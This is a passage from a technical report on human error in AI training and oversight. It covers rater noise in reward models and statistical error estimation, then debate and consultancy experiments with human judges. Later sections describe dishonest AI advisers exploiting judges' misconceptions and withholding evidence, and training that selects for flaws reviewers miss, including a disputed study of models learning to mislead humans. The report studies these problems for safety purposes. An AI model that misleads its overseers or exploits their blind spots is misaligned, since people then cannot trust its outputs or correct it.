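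To measure the effect, a company would need each rater's hours, pay and recent exposure to disturbing material, and their labels on a common set of comparisons with known answers. It should not increase anyone's exposure for an experiment, but it could reduce exposure for randomly chosen groups first and for everyone else later. If the groups' errors then differed in a consistent direction, the company would have evidence of a shared bias that it could not detect from agreement between raters.

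## What rater errors do to a reward model, and statistical ways to estimate them

Random rater errors shrink the score gaps that a reward model learns but usually leave the better response ahead. Errors that favor a feature such as length can put the worse response ahead, and a few such errors can do more damage than many random ones. Developers can estimate error rates without HRA if several people label the same comparisons. However, the usual method does not identify the causes of the errors, and it fails when most raters make the same mistake.

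### How guessing changes the scores

Suppose a share p of labels are coin tosses and the rest follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If Δ is the true score gap between responses A and B, and σ is the logistic function, raters prefer A this often:

P = (1 − p) × σ(Δ) + p / 2

In the HRA of the two programs, ambiguous guidelines gave a 24.4% chance of failure. If every rater who fails tosses a coin, p is 0.244. With a true gap of 2, raters who judge properly choose A 88.1% of the time, but only 78.8% of all labels favor A (0.756 × 0.881 + 0.122). A reward model trained on these labels learns a gap of about 1.3, or ln(0.788 / 0.212), because that is the gap that would produce 78.8% without rater errors.

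Subtracting ½ from both sides of the formula gives P − ½ = (1 − p) × (σ(Δ) − ½), so most labels still favor the better response unless every label is a random guess. But guessing makes a slight preference harder to detect. With p at 0.244, a company needs about 1.75 times as many labels (1 / 0.756²) to detect one.

Guessing shrinks large score gaps. However bad B is, 12.2% of the labels favor it, so direct comparisons cannot produce a fitted gap above about 2.0. Raj (2026) points out in *PEBS* that common training methods use the size of the score gap and not just the order, so shrunken gaps can affect the trained system even when the order is right.

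Now suppose the raters who fail choose the longer response instead of tossing a coin, and B is longer. The p / 2 in the formula disappears, because none of these labels favor A:

| True gap in favor of A | Fitted gap if 24.4% of labels are coin tosses | Fitted gap if the same 24.4% favor B for its length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.85 | 1.06 |

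A now loses whenever its true advantage is below about 0.67. When the better response is also the longer one, the same errors inflate a true advantage of 0.5 to 0.92. Either way, the reward model learns to favor length. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers can detect and reduce biases toward length and formatting more easily than a bias toward flattery.

### Experiments that add errors

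Researchers test these effects by deliberately corrupting labels, either flipping them or replacing them with coin tosses. A coin toss gives the right answer half the time, so flipping 10% of labels does as much damage as replacing 20% with coin tosses.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports how random labels affect reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether they pick the better of two responses. Accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% when 25% of labels were random, 75.7% when half were, and 53.2% when all were. A guessing rate like the one in the HRA example would therefore lower accuracy by about four percentage points.

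However, much of the damage may not show up in accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two small reward models on Anthropic's preference data with 0% to 50% of the labels flipped. With 10% flipped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but it chose a different response from the uncorrupted model on 11% of test pairs. Its average score gap halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%. The coin-toss formula predicts that small gaps will halve at 25%, which is between the two results.

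Random errors can also strengthen a bias. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were flipped. Length is easy to learn, so the reward model may rely on it more when the labels carry less information about quality.

Wu then had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, and scored the picks with the uncorrupted model. With half the labels flipped, the picks were no better than random. The corrupted model's own scores still rose as the number of responses grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

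**Flips on close pairs.** Wu found that flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This suggests a risk for projects that send only hard comparisons to people. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, and raters who guess on hard pairs would make fewer errors than that because they would get about half right.

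Raters would rarely catch a wrongly recorded label. Wu asked 50 online participants to explain their choices, but on four of 20 comparisons the screen showed the response they had rejected as their choice. They objected to only 9% of these swaps, though 40% of them showed some awareness of the swapping. Asking raters to justify a label is therefore a weak form of recovery.

Errors that depend on length do far more harm than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares the two kinds of flip on a 2.8-billion-parameter model and Anthropic's data. The length-dependent flips taught the model that shorter is better. The table gives accuracy on test pairs for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and for Dr. DPO, a version designed to tolerate wrong labels:

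| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | DPO, length-dependent flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, length-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

Flipping 10% of labels by length lowered ordinary DPO's accuracy more than flipping 40% at random. DPO's accuracy doesn't fall steadily as more labels are flipped, so differences of a point or two probably mean little. Dr. DPO handled random flips well, but with 20% or more length-dependent flips it did worse than guessing.

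The paper's own method, GAPO, held up better, with 58.3% accuracy at 20% length-dependent flips. It gives less weight to pairs whose preference margin shrinks most when the model's parameters shift slightly. These weights identify wrong labels only roughly. In a test with 20% random flips, 30% of the lowest-weighted pairs had flipped labels, compared with 17% of the highest-weighted pairs.

### Experiments that remove errors

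Researchers can also try to remove the errors already in public preference data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are noisy. If that noise were random, even a perfect model would match only 61% of the labels, but GAPO matched 66.8% of the test labels before anyone flipped any. This suggests that either the estimate is too high or many of the errors follow a pattern that models can learn.

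Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One of the best used a committee of six public reward models and treated a label as suspect if most of them disagreed with it. Yeh and Li then trained Llama 3 8B on each version of the data and had a separate reward model score its responses:

| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect labels removed | Suspect labels flipped |
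|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing suspect labels helped on all four datasets, while flipping them helped on only one. *RLTHF* (2025) also found a benefit from flipping the 25% of labels in Anthropic's data that conflicted with a reward model's predictions.

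Flipping a label is the right fix only if the rater picked the wrong response, but Yeh and Li found other problems when they read some of the suspect pairs. Many had poor prompts, such as a greeting or a vague question. In others, both responses were harmful, so neither label was useful. The gains may also be somewhat inflated, because the reward model that scored the results could have the same biases as the committee.

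Yeh and Li estimate that removing around 20–30% of pairs works best, but their results vary a lot. On UltraFeedback, removing the pairs with the smallest score gaps lowered the average score at every percentage they tried, to 3.99 with 10% removed and 3.73 with 40% removed.

### When errors hardly matter

Errors in how strongly a rater prefers a response do less harm than errors in which response the rater prefers. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* shifted ratings along the scale instead of randomizing them, RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. Raj adjusted for some raters stretching the 0–100 scale and others compressing it, which made predictions of individual raters' scores about 9% more accurate. Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%, because rescaling one rater's scores does not change their order.

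Some reward models also depend less on the labels. *PaTaRM* (2025) introduces one that generates its own criteria for each task, and flipping 10–20% of the labels did not hurt its best performance. Even with 50% flipped, it stayed well above a plain Bradley-Terry model. Labels contain no information at that rate, so its remaining accuracy must have come from the underlying language model's prior knowledge.

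When a program rewards the system for matching a stored answer, the evidence is mixed on how much errors in those answers harm training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that with up to 30% of the stored answers wrong, results in most settings were close to those with clean data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training still worked well with 60% wrong answers. But *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses at 20–30% and no safe level. With half the answers wrong, even algorithms designed to tolerate errors scored 3 to 7 percentage points below ordinary training on clean data.

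The result of the 60% experiment, which showed the most tolerance for errors, probably doesn't carry over to preference labels. The experiment changed the stored answers to random nearby numbers. The system would seldom give those numbers, so most of the wrong stored answers rewarded nothing, whereas a wrong preference label always rewards the worse response.

### Estimating error rates with Dawid-Skene

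The main alternative to HRA is to infer error rates from the labels. The standard method, introduced by Dawid and Skene in 1979, treats the right label for each item as unknown and gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater chooses each label, given the right one. With two possible labels, a rater has two error rates, or one in the simpler version that *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (2013) calls symmetric.

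The calculation alternates between two steps. It estimates the right labels from the raters' current error rates, then re-estimates the error rates from those labels, and repeats until the numbers settle. Suppose raters X, Y and Z each label the same 100 comparisons:

| Pattern | Comparisons | Chance that the majority is right, first round |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 57 | 99.7% |
| Only Z disagrees | 25 | 97% |
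| Only X disagrees | 9 | 75% |
| Only Y disagrees | 9 | 75% |

The estimate starts by assuming that the majority is always right, which gives X and Y error rates of 9% each and Z an error rate of 25%. These rates give the chances in the last column. For example, when only X disagrees, the majority consists of Y and the less reliable Z, so there is a 25% chance that X is right.

The second step uses these chances to count errors. Z is wrong in about 24.3 of the 25 comparisons where only Z disagrees, 2.25 of the nine where only X disagrees, 2.25 of the nine where only Y disagrees, and 0.2 of those where everyone agrees. The total is 29, so Z's estimated error rate rises from 25% to 29%, while X's and Y's rise to 9.9%. After further rounds, the estimates settle at 30% for Z and 10% for X and Y, without anyone having to know the right answers.

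The result assumes that each rater behaves the same way throughout and that raters' errors are independent given the correct label, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states. Shared mistakes break the second assumption. If raters X and Y misread the same guideline and make the same mistakes on 20% of comparisons, while an expert, Z, is always right, then X and Y always agree and Z disagrees with them 20% of the time. Dawid-Skene then estimates an error rate of 0% for X and Y and 20% for Z.

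HRA mostly studies effects that the first assumption rules out. Under that assumption, a rater who errs 10% of the time when rested and 30% when tired gets a single rate between the two.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies a confusion matrix of this kind to preference labels. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of 227 raters during training and finds that most are close to perfect, while a smaller group is much less reliable. But a rater with unusual tastes can also get a low score. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces most disagreements between raters to underspecified tasks and differences over response style, where no single label is right.

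### Rater skill and item difficulty

Dawid-Skene can underestimate a specialist's skill, because a rater who is assigned all the hard comparisons will look careless. Item-response models, which psychologists developed for exams, estimate skill and difficulty together. In the Rasch model of 1960, the chance of a right answer is σ(skill − difficulty). A rater with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time at difficulty 0 and 50% at difficulty 2.

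At difficulty 4 the figure is 12%, which is plausible for an exam question with many possible answers but too low for a choice between two responses, where guessing gives 50%, unless the comparison misleads people. A version that allows for guessing, ½ + ½ × σ(skill − difficulty), gives 94%, 75% and 56%. A company can separate skill from difficulty only if its raters' assignments overlap.

Many raters label too few items for a reliable estimate of their error rate. The usual remedy is to move each rater's observed rate toward the group average, by more when there is less data. The weight on the observed rate is the variance between raters divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance. Suppose raters err on an average of 20% of comparisons with known answers, with a standard deviation of five percentage points between raters. If a rater gets 8 of 20 wrong, the observed rate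 is 40%, but the best estimate is about 25%. With the same observed rate over 200 comparisons, the best estimate is about 35%.

### Preference training that allows for errors

A developer who knows the guessing rate, p, can include it in training. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses the coin-toss model of a rater. With p at 0.244, fitting (1 − p) × σ(Δ) + p / 2 to the labels, instead of σ(Δ) alone, recovers the true gap of 2 from labels that favor A 78.8% of the time. This method also limits the influence of any one label. A label that contradicts a gap of 10 carries a penalty of about 10 in ordinary training, but no label can carry a penalty above about 2.1 with this method.

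The correction depends on an accurate guessing rate. If the developer assumes 24.4% but the true rate is half that, the fitted gap is 2.8 instead of 2. Few HRA predictions are accurate to within a factor of two, so using an HRA estimate for this rate would be risky.

Other models use a reliability β, as Shi and colleagues did for their simulated raters, so that P = σ(β × Δ). *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes three versions, in which β is the same for everyone, differs between raters, or also depends on the context. A low β causes errors mostly on close pairs, while a high p causes them on obvious pairs too. Easy comparisons with known answers can therefore show which model fits better.

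Error rates can also vary between comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) predicts the chance of a flipped label from features of the pair. *CleanRM* (2026) uses a few clean labels to correct a large noisy set. One of its examples of noise is a rater preferring a response for its emotional validation, though others would call that a matter of taste.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate mistakes from forced choices by letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. Their model assumes that all raters have the same error rates, so it cannot show which raters or conditions produce more mistakes.

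### How the approaches compare with HRA

| Approach | Data needed | Before any labels exist | Causes | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | Task description and published tables | Gives an estimate | Suggests them | Gives an estimate, often a poor one |
| Dawid-Skene | Several raters per comparison | Cannot be used | Not identified | Needs new labels |
| Skill and difficulty models | Overlapping assignments | Cannot be used | Separates the rater from the item | Covers new pairings of the same raters and items |
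| Noise-tolerant training | Preference labels and often an error rate | Needs an assumed error rate | Usually not identified | Needs a new error rate |

HRA's main advantage is that a company can use it before hiring any raters, for example to choose between two screen designs. The other methods need labels. Once labels arrive, the statistical methods are likely to estimate error rates more accurately, but they cannot show whether a rater who gets 30% of labels wrong needs more time, clearer guidelines or a different job.

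### Working conditions as predictors

The two approaches fit together in one model, in which PSFs predict how often raters fail and the labels determine the size of each effect:

P(A preferred) = (1 − p) × σ(Δ) + p × g

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + u

The second line is a logistic regression. Each x is the value of a PSF, such as 1 for ambiguous guidelines and 0 for clear ones, and each b is that PSF's effect on the log odds of failure. The term u is the rater's own tendency to fail. In the first line, g is the chance that a rater who fails picks A, which has no equivalent in HRA. It is ½ if those raters guess, or σ(c × d) if they favor longer responses, where d is how much longer A is and c is the strength of the bias.

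HRA can supply starting values. Its estimates of 5% failure with clear guidelines and 24% with ambiguous ones give b₀ = −2.94 and b₁ = 1.81. If a tight deadline doubled the odds of failure, its b would be 0.69, and the model would predict failure about 10% of the time with the deadline alone and 39% with both the deadline and ambiguous guidelines. Raters who fail by guessing are still right half the time, so this model avoids the impossible error rates that multiplying can produce.

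The closest existing models don't include raters' working conditions. The predictors in *When Human Preferences Flip* describe the pair of responses being compared. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) makes reliability depend on information about the rater's context, which could include performance shaping factors (PSFs). Personal traits seem to be weak predictors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained little of raters' inconsistency. Raj found that gender explained under 2% of the variation in raters' baseline scores and that five other traits had no clear effect.

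Ordinary labels can't fit the model on their own because they don't separate the reward gap from guessing. A 78.8% preference for A could mean a gap of 2 with 24% guessing or a gap of 1.3 with none. Randomly assigning conditions helps to separate them. If raters choose A 88.1% of the time with clear guidelines and 78.8% with ambiguous ones, the share who judge properly must have fallen by about 24%, whatever the true gap. This gives only the relative change, and it assumes that the change in guidelines did not alter which response is better. Comparisons with known answers give the actual failure rate.

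The company would also have to:

- record the time limit, guideline version, screen and position in the session for every label
- include pairs where the better response is longer and pairs where it is shorter, to separate bias from guessing
- test conditions together as well as separately
- have each rater work under several conditions, so that a weak rater doesn't look like a bad screen.

Data would soon outweigh HRA's starting values. Suppose HRA gives an odds ratio of 6.1 for ambiguous guidelines, and its odds ratios are accurate to within a factor of ten 95% of the time. If an experiment found that ambiguous guidelines double the odds of failure, with a standard error of 0.3 on the log scale, then averaging the two estimates on that scale, weighted by their precision, would give an odds ratio of about 2.1. But if a condition never varied in the data, such as a screen that every rater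 used, the labels contain no information about its effect, and the company has only the HRA estimate.

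## Human judges in scalable oversight experiments

When people judge the work of an AI system that knows more than they do, they often accept its wrong answers. In two experiments with a single AI adviser, judges reached the right answer less than 40% of the time when the adviser was wrong. Hearing a second AI argue the other side has usually helped, though how much has varied widely. HRA accounts well for some of the judges' mistakes, such as missing an argument or deciding too soon, but poorly for an opponent that looks for the judge's weaknesses.

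### Deferring to an AI that is usually right

In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed those conversations in *Confirmation Bias* (2026). On factual questions, participants who ended up right sent an average of 4.5 messages, while those who ended up wrong sent 5.6, and participants did best when they asked the model nothing. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not in a task about long stories.

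Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose someone knows the answer to 20% of the questions and defers on the others to a model that is right 75% of the time. Together they will be right 80% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75), better than either alone, even though the person caught no errors by examining the model's reasoning. If the model is right 99% of the time, the gain over the model alone shrinks from five percentage points to 0.2.

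The message counts only weakly support this explanation. People probably send more messages about questions they find hard, so longer conversations would end in wrong answers more often even if the questioning helped.

Two new experiments tested whether simple forms of help would lead people to do more than defer. In the preliminary experiment, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They answered alone, talked with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants also read model-written arguments for both choices.

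Participants working alone were right 55% of the time. After talking with the model, they were right 69% of the time without the two arguments and 73% with them. Neither group was more accurate than the model, which was right 75% of the time, and the group without the arguments did significantly worse than the model.

In a longer version of the paper, also called *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that participants overcame the model's wrong answer in 72 of 192 cases (38%). In 20 of those 72, the model had changed its answer during the conversation. Participants who read both arguments did better when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, and this group's stated probabilities were less accurate overall.

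The main experiment gave participants much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

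The group with the research questions was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Some said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as confirmation. One wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

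In HRA terms, the research gave participants a chance to recover from an error. They had a reasonable amount of time and could revise their answers, but they rarely found a cue that revealed the mistake. Experts reviewed the research questions for the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. An analyst who gave recovery credit based only on the 20 minutes available would have been too optimistic.

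Both experiments used lay judges, two-choice questions, and models that are now old. They are evidence against these two kinds of help, but Recchia and colleagues caution that stronger protocols, such as multi-turn debates, could work better.

### Debate compared with a single adviser

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right about half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) was the first study in which debate helped human judges. Shorter debates on similar material had not helped judges the year before. The 2023 study had 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Debaters read a science fiction story and argued for opposing answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments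 and the short quotations they chose.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). They also needed fewer rounds in debates, averaging 2.7 compared with 4.0 in consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were no more accurate in debates (78%) than in consultancies (80%).

These judges had no prior opinion about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied judges who already had opinions about the subject, COVID-19. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views and half held skeptical ones, and they evaluated factual claims about the disease with help from GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% in debates and fell from 61% to 60% in consultancies. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates.

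In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 participants across five conditions, with questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Individual judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate, but was about 50% after consultancy.

The improvement is significant, but the final accuracy is poor. The debate condition had about 92 judges, based on the percentages. That gives a 95% range of about 47% to 68% for their final accuracy, so they may have done no better than random guessing. The final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance.

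Combining judges looked more promising. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before judges talked to each other and 62% afterward. This result is relevant to the Alignment Project's question about whether discussion would improve labels. The researchers had deliberately balanced the judges so that about half started with a true belief about the topic and half with a false one. Voting may help less in a rating project where most people share the same false belief.

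Average accuracy in consultancies hides a large difference between cases where the adviser was right and cases where it was wrong. The table combines figures from the experiments. The 88% figure is an estimate that assumes the human advisers were right in exactly half of the consultancies.

| Experiment | Adviser | Judges' accuracy, adviser right | Judges' accuracy, adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
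| Recchia and colleagues, preliminary experiment | GPT-3.5, in open conversation | 82% | 38% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o, arguing an assigned side | 84% | 37% |
| Michael and colleagues | Skilled human, arguing an assigned side | 88% | 60% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4, arguing an assigned side | 74% | 87% |

In the first two experiments, judges with a wrong adviser did worse than they would have by guessing. Time pressure or a cluttered screen alone could not have this effect. The last row is the exception because GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers, and judges noticed. Bad arguments from better models are unlikely to be so easy to spot.

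### Why judges got debates wrong

Michael and colleagues read the debates and consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 of each, and recorded the causes. A verdict could have several causes. The next table lists the main ones with the HRA failure modes and PSFs that seem closest, though another analyst might match some differently.

| Cause | Mistaken debates | Mistaken consultancies | Failure mode | Closest PSF |
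|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% | Detection | Attention and mental fatigue |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% | Understanding | Task complexity or unclear instructions |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% | Decision-making | Time pressure or training |
| Judge stopped right after changing sides | 8% | 4% | Decision-making | Time pressure or training |
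| Dishonest side played on a false intuition | 29% | 24% | Understanding | Mistaken picture of the situation |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% | Decision-making | None |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest adviser | Not applicable | 52% | Understanding | Incomplete or unreliable information |
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% | None for the judge | Incomplete information |

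The first four causes fit HRA well, and changes to the task might address them. Michael and colleagues propose making judges wait at least one more round after the opening statements or after changing their minds, so that the other side can answer the argument that just persuaded them.

Time pressure may not fully explain why judges ended debates early. The scoring rule deducted 0.05 points for each extra round, but judges were paid hourly, regardless of their score. An average round of debate gave them 0.09 bits of information, which outweighed the deduction on the same scale. Later rounds may have been less informative than earlier ones, but some judges probably felt sure too soon. When judges were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. Practice with feedback might help overconfident judges more than a longer time limit would.

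*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also lists inattention as a cause of judges' mistakes, and reports it more often for mistaken debates than for mistaken consultancies. The judges who trusted a wrong adviser without plausible evidence were all in consultancies. A second speaker thus seems to protect judges from trusting too easily, but also to give them more to read and overlook.

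The next three causes are harder to fit into HRA. An analyst could record a false intuition under the NRC's entry for a mistaken picture of how things work, but that entry describes a misconception people bring to the task. In a debate, the dishonest side can look for a misconception the judge has and build an argument around it. Similarly, a dishonest adviser leaves out exactly the quotation that would settle the question, whereas the information hidden by a broken gauge doesn't depend on what the operator needs to know.

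The chance of error depends on the opponent's skill as well as on the judge's working conditions. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled humans lowered judges' accuracy from 80% to 74% in consultancies and raised it from 78% to 84% in debates. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance, but both are in the direction one would expect if a skilled adviser misleads people better and a skilled opponent exposes more. None of the usual PSFs describes how persuasive the other party is. An analyst could add one, but its multiplier would change with each new model.

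The last cause in the table is an error by the honest debater, not the judge. In nearly half of the debates that judges decided wrongly, the honest debater overlooked useful evidence, and improving the judge's screen or schedule would not have supplied it.

### Training that selects for flaws people miss

A model can become persuasive without intending to deceive. HRA treats a task as unaffected by the errors of the person doing it, since a valve does not become harder to read because operators keep misreading it. In AI training, reviewers' errors do change the task. If reviewers reward outputs that look right, training removes the flaws they notice and leaves or even strengthens the ones they miss. Their error rate may then be far higher after training than the rate measured before it, even if the reviewers and their working conditions have not changed.

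Suppose 8% of a model's outputs have an obvious flaw, which reviewers miss 10% of the time, and 2% have a subtle flaw, which they miss 60% of the time. Overall, reviewers miss 20% of flawed outputs. Training then cuts the obvious flaws to 0.5% of outputs, while subtle flaws rise to 4%. Flawed outputs have fallen by more than half, but reviewers now miss 54% of them. A company that still used the old 20% miss rate would expect 0.9% of outputs to contain an unnoticed flaw, when the true figure is about 2.5%.

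In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect that when AI systems do safety research, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers have not learned to look for, and may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow. In ordinary research, later experiments often expose errors that reviewers missed. But if the error is in a judgment that a powerful system is safe, people may discover it only after deploying the system.

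Some of this fits HRA. AI systems can produce research faster than people can read it, so reviewers will face time pressure, which a company could relieve by hiring more reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues also mention training judges, designing better interfaces and organizing structured discussions, which are the kind of remedies HRA tends to suggest. They expect that these will not be enough, because human judgment has limits that better conditions do not remove.

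Their case is mainly theoretical, and direct evidence of the effect is disputed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's outputs before and after such training. Reviewers had three minutes to check an answer about a long story or ten minutes to check a program. Training barely improved the models' correctness, but reviewers approved their outputs more often and made more errors:

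| Task | Reviewers' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 41% | 48% |
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 43% | 59% |
| Programs | 31% | 46% |

Those results are unreliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. In a forum version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, they accept that training on human feedback generally creates an incentive to mislead people. The direction of the effect is therefore plausible, but the original study can't be used to estimate its size.

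A defender of HRA can reply that a company can measure error rates again whenever the model changes. Vendors already deliver labels in weekly batches, so a company could do this by including some outputs with known flaws in every batch.

The reply works only if the test flaws resemble the ones the current model produces. A company could start with *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a collection of long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, in which experts marked specific errors. The company could use these to check whether reviewers found the actual flaw. Most oversight studies have checked only the verdict, but a reviewer can reject a bad answer for the wrong reason.

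But a fixed set of flaws will become outdated as training removes the kinds it contains. To update it, a company would need experts to search the new model's outputs without a time limit, and the set would still exclude any flaw that the experts also missed. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing non-experts on tasks that experts find easy to judge, and testing reviewers on research problems that people have solved but the model has not seen. Both methods provide known answers, so they cannot show how often people err on questions that no expert can answer. Repeated measurement therefore answers the objection much better for ordinary rating than for the hardest oversight.

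### A debate protocol that tolerates some errors

Developers could design a debate that still works when some human answers are wrong, instead of estimating where people err. *AI safety via debate* (2018), which proposed the method, left open whether people judge well enough for it to succeed. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have since sketched a protocol whose rules allow for a limited number of human mistakes.

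In the theory of debate, a large question breaks down into many small ones that a person can answer. Answering them all would take too long, so two AI debaters argue over which ones matter. One debater, Alice, tries to show that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to show that it is false. The key assumption is that people answer at most a fraction ε of the small questions wrongly, though nobody knows which:

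P(the human answer to x is wrong) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from a distribution μ

The new rule lets Bob mark some questions in advance, up to a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters are as capable as the theory requires, Alice wins only if her argument survives the errors Bob chooses. The protocol therefore covers systematic errors as well as random ones, since Bob can place errors wherever they would do the most harm.

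Suppose μ consists of 500 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark five. If Alice's argument is a single chain of 20 questions, Bob can break it by marking one of them. But if she can prove the statement in six ways that share no questions, he can break at most five, and she wins.

The choice of μ matters a great deal. If μ covered 10,000 questions, Bob could mark 100. He could then block all six of Alice's proofs, or every question relevant to the statement if there were few enough. True statements would lose because Alice could not give a sufficiently redundant argument for them.

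μ could mean either the questions people normally answer or the questions that trained debaters bring to them. People might be wrong on only 1% of normal questions but usually wrong on the strange ones that debaters steer toward. A low error rate on normal questions would then give no assurance of safety. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to measure human errors on those questions, and measure them again if the debaters changed.

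HRA can estimate human error probabilities such as ε, but its estimates are too imprecise to distinguish an ε of 1% from one of 10%. Measuring ε directly would be better. If a team of experts with plenty of time checked 300 randomly chosen answers and found no errors, the developers could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 1%. This again assumes that the experts can recognize the right answer. HRA might be more useful for lowering ε, by suggesting which working conditions to improve before the measurement.

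The protocol also has a practical problem, because Bob cannot list every question he would mark. The suggested solution is to save a copy of him at the start of the debate. The copy decides whether to mark each question as it comes up, and developers test it on random questions from μ to check that it does not mark too many. But the copy would have to foresee which questions would matter before the debate began. The theoretical result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is uncertain how much of it holds for real ones. The proposal is still a sketch and has not been tested in an experiment with human judges.

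### Modeling judges with signal detection theory

Measuring how judges respond to right and wrong answers separately is the basis of signal detection theory, which grew out of research on perception. It describes a judge with two numbers. Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well the judge distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. The criterion, or c, measures how much evidence of a problem the judge needs before rejecting an answer. If H is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and F is the share of right answers that the judge rejects, then:

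d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell right from wrong, and a positive c means that the judge leans toward accepting. These are the values for the advisers in the earlier table:

| Adviser | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, in open conversation | 0.6 | 0.6 |
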